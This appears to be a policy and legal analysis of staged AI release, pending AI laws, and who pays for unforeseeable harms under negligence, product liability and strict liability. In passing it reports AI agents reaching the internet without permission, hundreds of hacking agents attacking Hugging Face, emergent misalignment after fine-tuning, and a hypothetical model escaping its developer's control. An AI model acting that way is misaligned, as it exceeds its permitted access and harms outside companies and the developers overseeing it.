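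### How to release a model in stages

A developer can also limit how many people use a model until it has a longer record. Suppose customers use it a million times without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably no higher than three per million. Ten million more uses could therefore lead to up to about 30 serious failures, so expanding access that far is acceptable only if that many failures would be acceptable.

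More generally, after *n* uses without a failure, another *m* uses could bring up to 3*m*/*n* failures on average. If a regulator will tolerate at most *H* failures in the next stage, then:

*m* ≤ *Hn*/3

If the regulator tolerates 30 failures, each stage can be ten times as large as the record so far, and a model with a million clean uses can pass a billion in three more stages. If the regulator tolerates three failures, each stage can only double the record, and reaching a billion takes ten stages. With one tolerated failure, reaching a billion takes 25 stages.

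This calculation is cautious, because at three failures per million the first would appear after about 330,000 uses on average, and a company that notices it quickly and can withdraw the model would rarely let all 30 happen. But if the company notices only one failure in ten, a clean record of a million uses shows only that the rate is below 30 per million, and 300 failures could occur in the next stage. Some harms also take weeks to appear, so a company should leave the most recent uses out of its count.

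The first customers also have to resemble the later ones. If a company begins with its own staff and a few friendly businesses, it will learn little about what children or criminals will do with the model.

Staged release does not protect against a catastrophe. If a regulator will accept only about a 1% chance of a single failure, *H* is 0.01 and each stage can increase the record by only 1/300. Doubling the record would take more than 200 stages. For harms this severe, the developer needs either a limit that makes them impossible or very strong evidence of another kind.

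### What an update does to the evidence

A million uses without a failure are evidence about the version of the model that people used. If the developer trains it further, the new version strictly speaking has no record. Discarding the old record entirely would be too harsh, because most of the model's behaviour will probably be the same, but the developer has to show that.

Suppose the company replays 20,000 old conversations through both versions and finds none in which the new one does worse. By the 3/n rule, the new version could still do worse in up to 150 conversations per million. Adding the old version's bound of three per million gives 153 per million, about 50 times the bound before the update. Ten million uses could now produce about 1,500 failures instead of 30. To keep the limit at 30, the company would have to restrict the next stage to fewer than 200,000 uses.

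Replays are easy to run, and a million of them would lower the bound to six per million. But they show only how the new version responds to messages customers wrote to the old one. If the new version's answers would lead customers to ask different questions, the replays won't show how those conversations would continue.

Buhl and colleagues' example allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for extra training equal to about a tenth of the computing power of the original training. A developer that uses up this allowance must write a new safety case. This is a sensible precaution against gradual gains in ability, but the fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment would have used only a tiny fraction of the allowance. Because the amount of training is a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed, even a small update needs a fresh comparison.

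Aviation regulators have the same problem. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a modification of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and concentrated its review on what was new. That was reasonable in principle, but the FAA still approved MCAS, a new flight-control system that contributed to two fatal crashes.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main requirement before release | Provision for failures that tests miss |
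|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, Code voluntary | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | Safety margins, open-ended testing and monitoring |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Incident reports |
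| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluation by independent organisations | Government power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval | Government power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing against binding standards | Emergency power to stop a model |

The European rules make the most explicit allowance for surprises. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable new models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which includes open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, a margin for error in risk assessments, and monitoring after release. It lists gradual release as a possible safeguard,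 but developers can choose others.

California relies on transparency, which here means publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a document about each model, according to LawAI, a research institute. SB 53 has required this of large developers since January 2026. The state doesn't approve models or set a pass mark, so the law mainly helps outsiders notice when a developer's argument is weak. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

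Congress has not passed any of the three federal proposals. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. Hashim and colleagues say that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, like the other two bills, would leave stronger state laws in place.

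The FRONTIER bill would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Both bills rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. Requiring approval is stricter than imposing a duty to publish, but it will miss the same faults if it depends on the same tests.

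The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators might also hear engineers' doubts directly, which the FAA often did not at Boeing. But they would have to keep up with the technology and remain independent of the people they worked beside. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government could use it against a failure nobody had predicted if someone noticed in time and the developer could still withdraw the model.

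Frontier developers may have to hire outside auditors before any of these bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given them a deadline of 31 December to do so. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will resemble the FAA's designee system, and the government will have to judge whether the auditors are competent and free to report bad news.

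Anthropic has suggested giving the government a narrower power to block models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could act only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

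There is a reasonable argument for requiring officials to foresee a harm before they block a model. A government that could block any model because it might do something unimaginable could block every model, or only those of companies it disliked. But the effect of this requirement depends largely on what officials would have to foresee. They could never act to prevent an epistemic accident if they had to identify its mechanism, but the requirement would be much easier to meet if they only had to show that a model with access to other companies' systems might attack those systems for some reason. SB 53 raises the same question, because it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one.

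## How does the law treat harm that could not have been foreseen?

If nobody could have foreseen a harm, the victim usually bears the loss. But courts mostly ask whether anyone could have foreseen the kind of harm, rather than the exact events, so a company may have to pay even if its model failed in a way that no researcher had described. Strict liability requires defendants to pay for harm even if they were not careless, but most versions still excuse them for some dangers that nobody could have discovered.

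### Negligence and the kind of harm

In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, asked whether the oil was dangerous, and let them resume once he was satisfied that it would not burn on water. Two days later, molten metal fell on cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

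The wharf's owners sued the ship's operators. The trial judge found that the operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would catch fire on water. Under an English precedent from 1921 they still had to pay, because a careless person was liable for every direct result of the carelessness. In 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. It held that a careless person has to pay only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen, which in this case included oil fouling the wharf but not fire burning it down.

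Negligence law generally excludes liability for unforeseeable harm because people cannot guard against a danger they have no reason to imagine. The Privy Council also thought it unjust to make someone pay for an unrelated disaster because of a trivial lapse. The drawback is that a victim of carelessness can go uncompensated.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 they won. On the evidence in their case, the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known there was a slight risk of fire. Stopping the spill would have been easy and cost nothing, so even a slight risk was reason enough to stop it. The wharf's owners had been in no position to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because they would then have been careless to go on welding, and under local law at the time their own carelessness would have defeated their claim. The courts therefore found the same fire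 unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other, partly because the claimants had reason to prove different things.

A harm can be foreseeable in kind even if the way it happens is not. In Edinburgh in 1958, Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, badly burning the younger boy. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in his favour because anyone could have expected a child playing with a lamp to get burned, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

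*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) went the other way. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a vat of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Factories had used such lids for about twenty years, and nobody knew that extreme heat would make the material release water, which then turned to steam. The employer could have foreseen that a falling lid might splash someone, but the English Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of harm and ruled against the injured man.

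The accident in *Doughty* was an epistemic accident, and the victim bore the loss. But the decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, because both victims were burned by something that everyone knew could burn them. As in the gardening case, much depends on how narrowly the harm is described, and the courts have no precise rule for choosing a description.

Judges have sometimes taken care not to judge past conduct by later knowledge. In 1947 two patients at an English hospital became paralysed after routine operations. The hospital had stored glass containers of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. No one at the time knew that this could happen. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Justice Denning wrote: "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The court found the hospital not liable, but Denning added that a hospital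 that continued the practice after this warning would be negligent. The airline BOAC had a similar warning after the second Comet crash.

### Following industry custom

An epistemic accident usually involves a belief that a whole industry shares, so a defendant will want to show that everyone else did the same. Evidence of common practice is useful but not a complete defence. In March 1928, two American tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard a storm warning on the radio and taken shelter. These two had no working radios, and hardly any tug company supplied radios to its tugs.

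The federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owners liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry's usual practice is often reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so a careful owner would have installed one even if competitors did not.

The tug owners knew about storms and radios but had not bought radios. In *Doughty*, the whole industry lacked knowledge that no one could simply have bought. An AI developer that tests hacking agents on internet-connected machines because its rivals do is in the tug owners' position, since the danger is obvious and the precaution is available.

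### Product liability in the United States

In the 1960s American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which meant a victim no longer had to show that the manufacturer had been careless. But judges disagreed about whether manufacturers were liable for dangers that nobody could have known about when the product was sold.

In *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), workers who had become ill from asbestos sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers offered a "state of the art" defence, claiming that no one could have discovered the danger at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defence. According to ELR's summary of the case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), the court thought blame was irrelevant to strict liability, so it treated the manufacturers as if they had known of the danger, regardless of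 whether science could have revealed it.

The court also gave practical reasons. Manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries among their customers through prices and insurance, while a sick worker could not. Liability would encourage companies to pay for safety research, and it would spare juries the confusing task of deciding what scientists could have discovered decades earlier if someone had funded the work.

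It was a convenient case for announcing such a rule, because it was doubtful that the manufacturers had been ignorant of the danger. An extract from the opinion in vLex's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982) describes a substantial dispute about what they knew and when. A judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could be taken to have known of the danger by the mid-1930s.

Two years later the same court retreated in *Feldman v Lederle*. A woman's teeth had become discoloured because she took a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child. Lederle, the drug's maker, said that nobody had known of this side effect when it wrote the warnings. The court held that a drug company must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". According to ELR's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs* (1984), the court also limited *Beshada* to its own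 facts. The court repeated the knowledge test in a later stage of the case (Leagle's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*).

The decision in *Feldman* still favours victims in one respect, because the manufacturer has to prove that knowledge of the danger was unavailable. CounselStack's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* reproduces a letter of November 1962 in which Lederle asked the American drug regulator to let it add a warning about discoloured teeth. From that date at the latest, the company could hardly have called the danger unknowable.

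Most American courts have come down closer to *Feldman*. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It does not bind courts, but many follow it. The *Restatement* has three tests:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A bottle with a hidden crack is an example.
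- A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A product has inadequate warnings if reasonable ones would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

Liability for manufacturing defects is therefore truly strict, while the tests for design and warnings are close to negligence. This probably helps AI developers, because every copy of a model is identical and bad advice will usually look like a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. A victim could argue that dangerous advice is a manufacturing defect because no developer intends it, but courts normally look for a departure from the product's specification.

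American courts also haven't settled when to treat AI software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies under product liability law, but only for claims that concerned the design of its app.

### Europe's development risk defence

A 1985 European Community directive made producers strictly liable for defective products. A product counted as defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. As a compromise with industry, the directive included a development risk defence. A producer could escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

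Britain's version of this defence, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, depended on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission thought this wording reintroduced negligence, because a court might excuse a producer for knowing only what its competitors knew. It took Britain to the European Court of Justice in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95.

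The Commission lost because the court found no proof that British judges would misread the Act. But the court held producers to a demanding standard, the most advanced knowledge in the world, regardless of what they or their industry actually knew, as long as that knowledge was accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European producer could not fairly be expected to know of that research, though it could be expected to know of research published in English at an American university.

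Distance and language are now much weaker excuses for not knowing about published research. Betley's team, for example, posted its work on emergent misalignment online in English, where any developer could read it. A developer would still not be expected to know about results that a rival had kept secret.

Another difficulty arises when people know a danger exists but cannot tell which products have it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in England after catching hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of that time no test could show which. The authority argued that it could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag.

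Mr Justice Burton ruled that the defence covers only unknown dangers. Once a producer knows that some of its products may carry a defect, it supplies them at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which ones are defective. He also refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections when he decided whether the blood was defective, since the public was entitled to expect clean blood. A Dutch court had taken a different view of the defence in 1999, accepting it when a patient caught HIV from blood that had passed the available tests. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another English judge also differed from him, and thought that whether a risk was avoidable could sometimes matter in deciding whether a product was defective.

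Burton's reading would make the defence of little use to AI developers. Every developer knows that its models sometimes give false and dangerous answers, even if it cannot say which answers will be wrong. If that tendency is the defect, everyone has known about it for years. To use the defence, the developer would need to persuade a court that the defect was much more specific, such as a change in behaviour that nobody had ever observed.

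### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules.

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, which ends a long dispute over whether it counts as one. According to the directive's preamble, an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

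Under Article 5, only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation. Article 6 covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. Under Article 15, a company cannot use its contract with the customer to escape liability.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Under Article 9, a victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Companies can rebut these presumptions.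 But a presumption of defect does not defeat the development risk defence, because that defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether it existed.

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence but changes the period it covers, which makes a large difference for AI. The relevant knowledge is what was available when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates.

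Suppose a company launches an assistant in January 2027. In March, researchers publish a paper describing a new way such assistants fail, and in May that failure injures a customer. Under the old directive, the company could rely on what scientists knew in January. Under the new one, the customer can argue that the March paper counts, because the company could still update the assistant in May. The word "or" in the new directive lets the company argue that it is enough that the failure was unknown in January. But the preamble refers only to the period of control, which supports the customer's argument, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

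The text sets no grace period after a discovery, so a court will have to decide how to treat an injury that occurs the day after the discovery is published. It is also unclear whether a developer still controls a model once people have downloaded its parameters, since the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects caused by software, by updates or by the lack of a necessary safety update, if these are within the manufacturer's control. If a company's June update makes its assistant defective, the company can't defend itself by showing that the January version was fine. It can still use the development risk defence if nobody could have discovered what the June update would do.

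### National choices and what remains outside

Article 18 allows member states to exclude the development risk defence. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also pass new ones, but these must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A state could therefore try to remove the defence for certain AI systems, though it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

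*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. At the time of the survey, less than four months before the deadline for writing the directive into national law, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had shown no public progress.

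*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed the new act, on 8 October, and published it on 27 October, while Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Delay matters because a directive binds states and does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. An Austrian victim might have to sue under the old law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allowed.

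The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

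In Great Britain the 1987 Act still applies, but it is doubtful whether it covers software that people download or use online. The Law Commission's *Product liability* describes a review of the law that is open for comments until 14 January 2027. The commission provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems and to keep the existing defences, with some updates for digital products. It expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. Northern Ireland must instead implement the European directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

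### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that courts make people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless.

In England, this rule does not cover unforeseeable harm. For years, a tannery near Cambridge spilled small amounts of solvent on its floor. The solvent seeped into the ground and eventually reached a borehole 1.3 miles away, and the water company that owned it had to spend about £1 million on a new source. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords accepted that the rule covers storing solvent in the quantities the tannery kept. But the tannery did not have to pay, because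 when the spills happened, a reasonable person there would have expected the solvent to evaporate, and nobody could have foreseen that it would contaminate a distant water supply.

American law reaches a similar result. The American Law Institute's later *Restatement* on physical and emotional harm calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

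The harm must also come from the risk that makes the activity so dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington State rejected the farmer's claim because strict liability for blasting exists to protect people from flying debris and shock waves, not from the risk that vibrations will frighten nervous mink.

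AI would be an addition to the category of abnormally dangerous activities. Chatbots are very widely used, which counts against including them. Testing how well AI agents can hack is a better candidate, because few organisations do it and the July 2026 incidents made the danger foreseeable. But a developer could argue that cutting the test machines' outside connections removes most of the danger. An activity that reasonable care can make safe is not abnormally dangerous, so the victim would have to prove negligence.

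### Who pays for one wrong dose?

The gardening assistant is an example of how these rules differ in practice. Suppose its wrong dose made a gardener seriously ill, even though the company had found no errors in its 20,000 replays and no customer had complained. Suppose also that no researcher anywhere had discovered that mentioning a pet could cause such errors.

The table compares two versions of the company. One had no automatic label check. The other had a well-tested check, but it missed the wrong dose because of another effect that nobody had discovered.

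| Rule | Who pays if there was no label check? | Who pays if a well-tested check failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company | The gardener |
| American product liability under the *Restatement* | The company, if the court treats the assistant as a product | Probably the gardener |
| *Beshada*, if courts applied it beyond asbestos | The company, unless it gave an adequate warning | The company, unless it gave an adequate warning |
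| EU directive, where the defence is available | The company | The company if the court follows *A v National Blood Authority*, and otherwise perhaps the gardener |
| EU directive in Finland | The company | The company |
| Britain's 1987 Act | The company, if the court treats the assistant as a product | As under the EU directive, if the court treats the assistant as a product |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | The gardener | The gardener |

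In negligence, the gardener can easily show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, since anyone could foresee that an assistant might give a dangerous dose. He also has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a company that installed and tested a good check probably did take it. The American design test gives the same result. The gardener can point to the label check as an obvious alternative design if the company lacked one, but to win against the company that had it, he would have to propose a better design.

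Under the European directive, it does not matter how careful the company was. A dose ten times too strong is less safe than a customer is entitled to expect, so liability depends on whether the development risk defence applies. A court will reject that defence if it defines the defect as a tendency to give wrong doses, because it was well known that AI models made such errors, but it might accept the defence if it defines the defect as the undiscovered effect.

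Even where the company is liable, Article 13 allows a court to reduce the gardener's compensation if he was partly at fault, and the company would certainly ask why he had not read the label. A customer who paid for the assistant may also have a claim in contract, depending on the terms and on consumer law.

If the company had built its assistant on another developer's frontier model, the gardener could try to sue that developer too. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and he could claim the full amount from either. But he would have to show that the original model was defective. If the company's own fine-tuning had introduced the fault, the developer would have a good defence.

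The new directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had been in force in July 2026. Article 5 gives companies no right to compensation, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never placed on the market. The company would have had to rely mainly on negligence. OpenAI could have argued that nobody foresaw hundreds of agents working together, but a court that followed *Hughes* would probably have asked only whether a break-in by hacking agents was foreseeable, and OpenAI's staff had known since May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission.

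## Should developers pay for harm they could not have foreseen?

Developers should generally pay when their models injure outsiders, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Liability spares victims from bearing losses that someone else's model caused. It also gives developers a reason to look for failures that research could expose, though it can't prevent the rest. The argument is weaker for harm to paying customers, and no liability rule works well when the damage exceeds the developer's assets.

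### The case against

Economists usually justify liability by its effect on behaviour. A company that has to pay for accidents will try to prevent them as long as prevention costs less, but only if it knows what to prevent. If English law had made the employer in *Doughty* pay ten times the injured man's losses, the factory would still have used its asbestos-cement lid, because nobody knew the lid was dangerous.

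Liability for unknown dangers may also keep useful products off the market. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage, although the evidence for a link was weak. Several companies stopped selling it, and for a time Lederle, the defendant in *Feldman*, was the only American supplier. If Lederle had stopped too, children who then caught whooping cough would have had nobody to sue for the lack of a vaccine.

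Either the developer or the victim has to bear the loss. Charging a developer that took every reasonable precaution can seem unfair, but the victim is usually blameless too, and the developer at least chose to release the model and hoped to profit from it. A manufacturer can also spread the loss through its prices, as the court in *Beshada* pointed out. If 50 million customers share a loss of $500 million, each pays $10, while a single victim might be ruined. However, lawsuits are an expensive way to spread losses, because legal costs take a large share of what defendants pay.

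### Care and activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared how the two rules affect a company's choices. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore takes care, but has no reason to consider that doing more of the activity causes more accidents. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident it causes, so it considers both how careful to be and how much of the activity to do.

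Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution in its hacking tests, but each run still has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $20 million of damage to an outsider. The expected damage is $2,000 per run. The developer learns a lot from the first 100 runs, which are worth $5,000 each to it, but the next 900 are worth only $500 each. Under negligence, it makes all 1,000 runs. Under strict liability, it stops after 100, because the other 900 would be worth $450,000 to it but cost it $1.8 million in expected damages.

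The developer can decide how many tests to run without knowing how one might go wrong. It needs only a rough idea of how often tests go wrong and how much damage they cause. A court could in principle find the developer negligent for running 1,000 tests instead of 100, but Shavell thought courts rarely judge how much of an activity a defendant should do, because they would have to know what each additional unit was worth.

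Strict liability, however, gives victims less reason to be careful if they are sure of compensation. Courts can reduce payments to careless victims, but this doesn't make victims consider how much they use a risky product. The gardener could have read the label or relied on the assistant less often. Hugging Face could have strengthened its defences, but it had no say in how many agents OpenAI launched. Strict liability therefore makes most sense when the developer controls most of the risk and the victim never agreed to it.

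### Is it worth looking for a hidden flaw?

In 1992, Shavell extended the comparison between strict liability and negligence to companies that can pay to learn about a risk before they act. Under strict liability, a company that finds and removes a danger avoids all the damages it would have owed. Under negligence, its incentive to investigate depends on whether courts expect it to have done so.

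Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $500 million of damage to outsiders. The developer might estimate this chance from its record of past surprises. It can spend $10 million on research that has a 40% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists. Repairing the flaw would cost another $25 million.

The chance that the flaw exists and the research exposes it is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The research therefore prevents $20 million of damage on average (4% of $500 million). The research and any repair cost $11 million on average ($10 million plus a 4% chance of a $25 million repair). Society therefore gains $9 million on average if the developer does the research.

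Under strict liability, a developer that skips the research expects to pay 10% of $500 million, or $50 million. If it does the research, it expects to spend $11 million, and it still faces a 6% chance that the flaw exists and escapes detection, which adds an expected $30 million. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a developer that has only $200 million to pay claims.

| Rule | Skips research | Does research | Skips research, $200 million to pay claims | Does research, $200 million to pay claims |
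|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $41 million | $20 million | $23 million |
| Negligence, if the court calls the flaw unforeseeable | $0 | $11 million | $0 | $11 million |
| Negligence, if the court expects the research | $50 million | $11 million | $20 million | $11 million |

Under strict liability, a well-funded developer does the research because it saves the developer $9 million, the same amount that society gains. If courts treat the flaw as unforeseeable, the developer skips the research because it would owe nothing for the flaw. Doing the research could even leave the developer worse off, because once it knows about the flaw, it has to make the repair or become negligent.

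A court can correct this by expecting developers to do such research, but the victim may also have to prove that the research would probably have prevented the harm. If the research had only a 40% chance of preventing it, a developer could admit that it should have done the research and still win the case, because the research would probably have failed.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability alone is an inadequate and in some respects perverse way to govern frontier AI. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, so Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate properly. Strict liability removes one reason to avoid looking for flaws, since the developer pays for the harm a flaw causes whether or not it knew about the flaw. But the developer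 still decides how much to investigate based on its own estimate of the risk, and an overconfident developer may put the chance of a flaw at 1% instead of 10% and skip the research.

The case against strict liability is right about flaws that no research could have exposed, because liability for them would not lead to any research. But developers could often find a flaw that nobody knows about yet. Emergent misalignment is an example, since any developer could have afforded to ask the casual questions that exposed it.

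The worry about useful products is also partly justified. Suppose the model would earn its developer $30 million and be worth another $50 million to customers beyond what they pay. That total of $80 million is well above the $41 million that research, repairs and remaining damage would cost on average. But under strict liability, the developer would lose $11 million by releasing the model, so unless it can charge more, it will keep a worthwhile model off the market. If the extra value to customers were only $5 million, strict liability would rightly stop the release, while a negligence rule that excused the flaw would allow it.

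### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. With $200 million to pay claims, the developer in the example expects to lose $20 million without the research and $23 million with it, so even strict liability no longer gives it a financial reason to do the research. The research pays off for the developer only if it has more than $275 million to lose. If the flaw could cause $50 billion of damage, the research would prevent $2 billion of damage on average, but the developer with $200 million would still skip it.

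A negligence rule can work better here. If the court expects developers to do the research, a poor developer that does it escapes all liability and saves $9 million on average. But the court has to judge what research was reasonable, which is hard when nobody knew what to look for.

Wealthy developers have the same problem on a larger scale. A company with $100 billion to lose would pay up to $4 billion for a 4% chance of avoiding that loss. If the flaw could cause $1 trillion of damage, society would pay up to $40 billion for the same chance.

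### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that developers instead pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals that they took it. The victim of the smaller accident would receive compensation plus punitive damages. Punitive damages are normally an extra payment meant to punish a defendant, but here they would reflect the uninsurable risk that the developer had imposed on everyone else.

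The calculation could go as follows. Suppose that a model, when released, had a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million. Suppose it also had a 1% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, such as escaping its developer's control and destroying $20 million of another company's data. If the smaller accident happens, the punitive damages should be:

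$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

When it releases the model, the developer then expects to pay $10 million for the catastrophic risk, as it would if courts could collect damages for the catastrophe itself. Weil would also award higher damages when the precautions that prevent the smaller accident would reduce the catastrophic risk too.

The victim would have to prove how likely a catastrophe was, which would be difficult because it did not happen and nothing like it ever had. Jurors would already know about the accident, and hindsight bias would probably make the danger seem greater to them. The award would also depend heavily on the estimate. It should be $10 billion if the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000, but $100 million if it was one in ten million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of 100.

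American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil accepts that this would have to change. The punitive award in the example is also 50 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

Some people will also think it unfair for one developer to pay $1 billion while another, which took the same risk and was lucky, pays nothing. Weil essentially replies that both faced the same expected cost when they took the risk. Giving the whole $1 billion to a company that lost $20 million is harder to justify, but a legislature could send most of it to a public fund.

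The proposal suits dangers that first appear in recognisable smaller versions. After the attack on Hugging Face, a court could at least have asked how likely a more destructive escape had been. If no smaller version came first, courts could not award punitive damages before the catastrophe. Developers must also be able to pay the award, so Weil would require them to carry insurance.

### What insurers can price

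Insurers prefer to set prices from long records of claims, which frontier AI does not have. If five developers have each operated for six years without a catastrophic claim, the 3/n rule shows only that the chance of one is below about 10% per developer per year. That would justify an annual premium anywhere from almost nothing to $10 million for a policy that pays up to $100 million.

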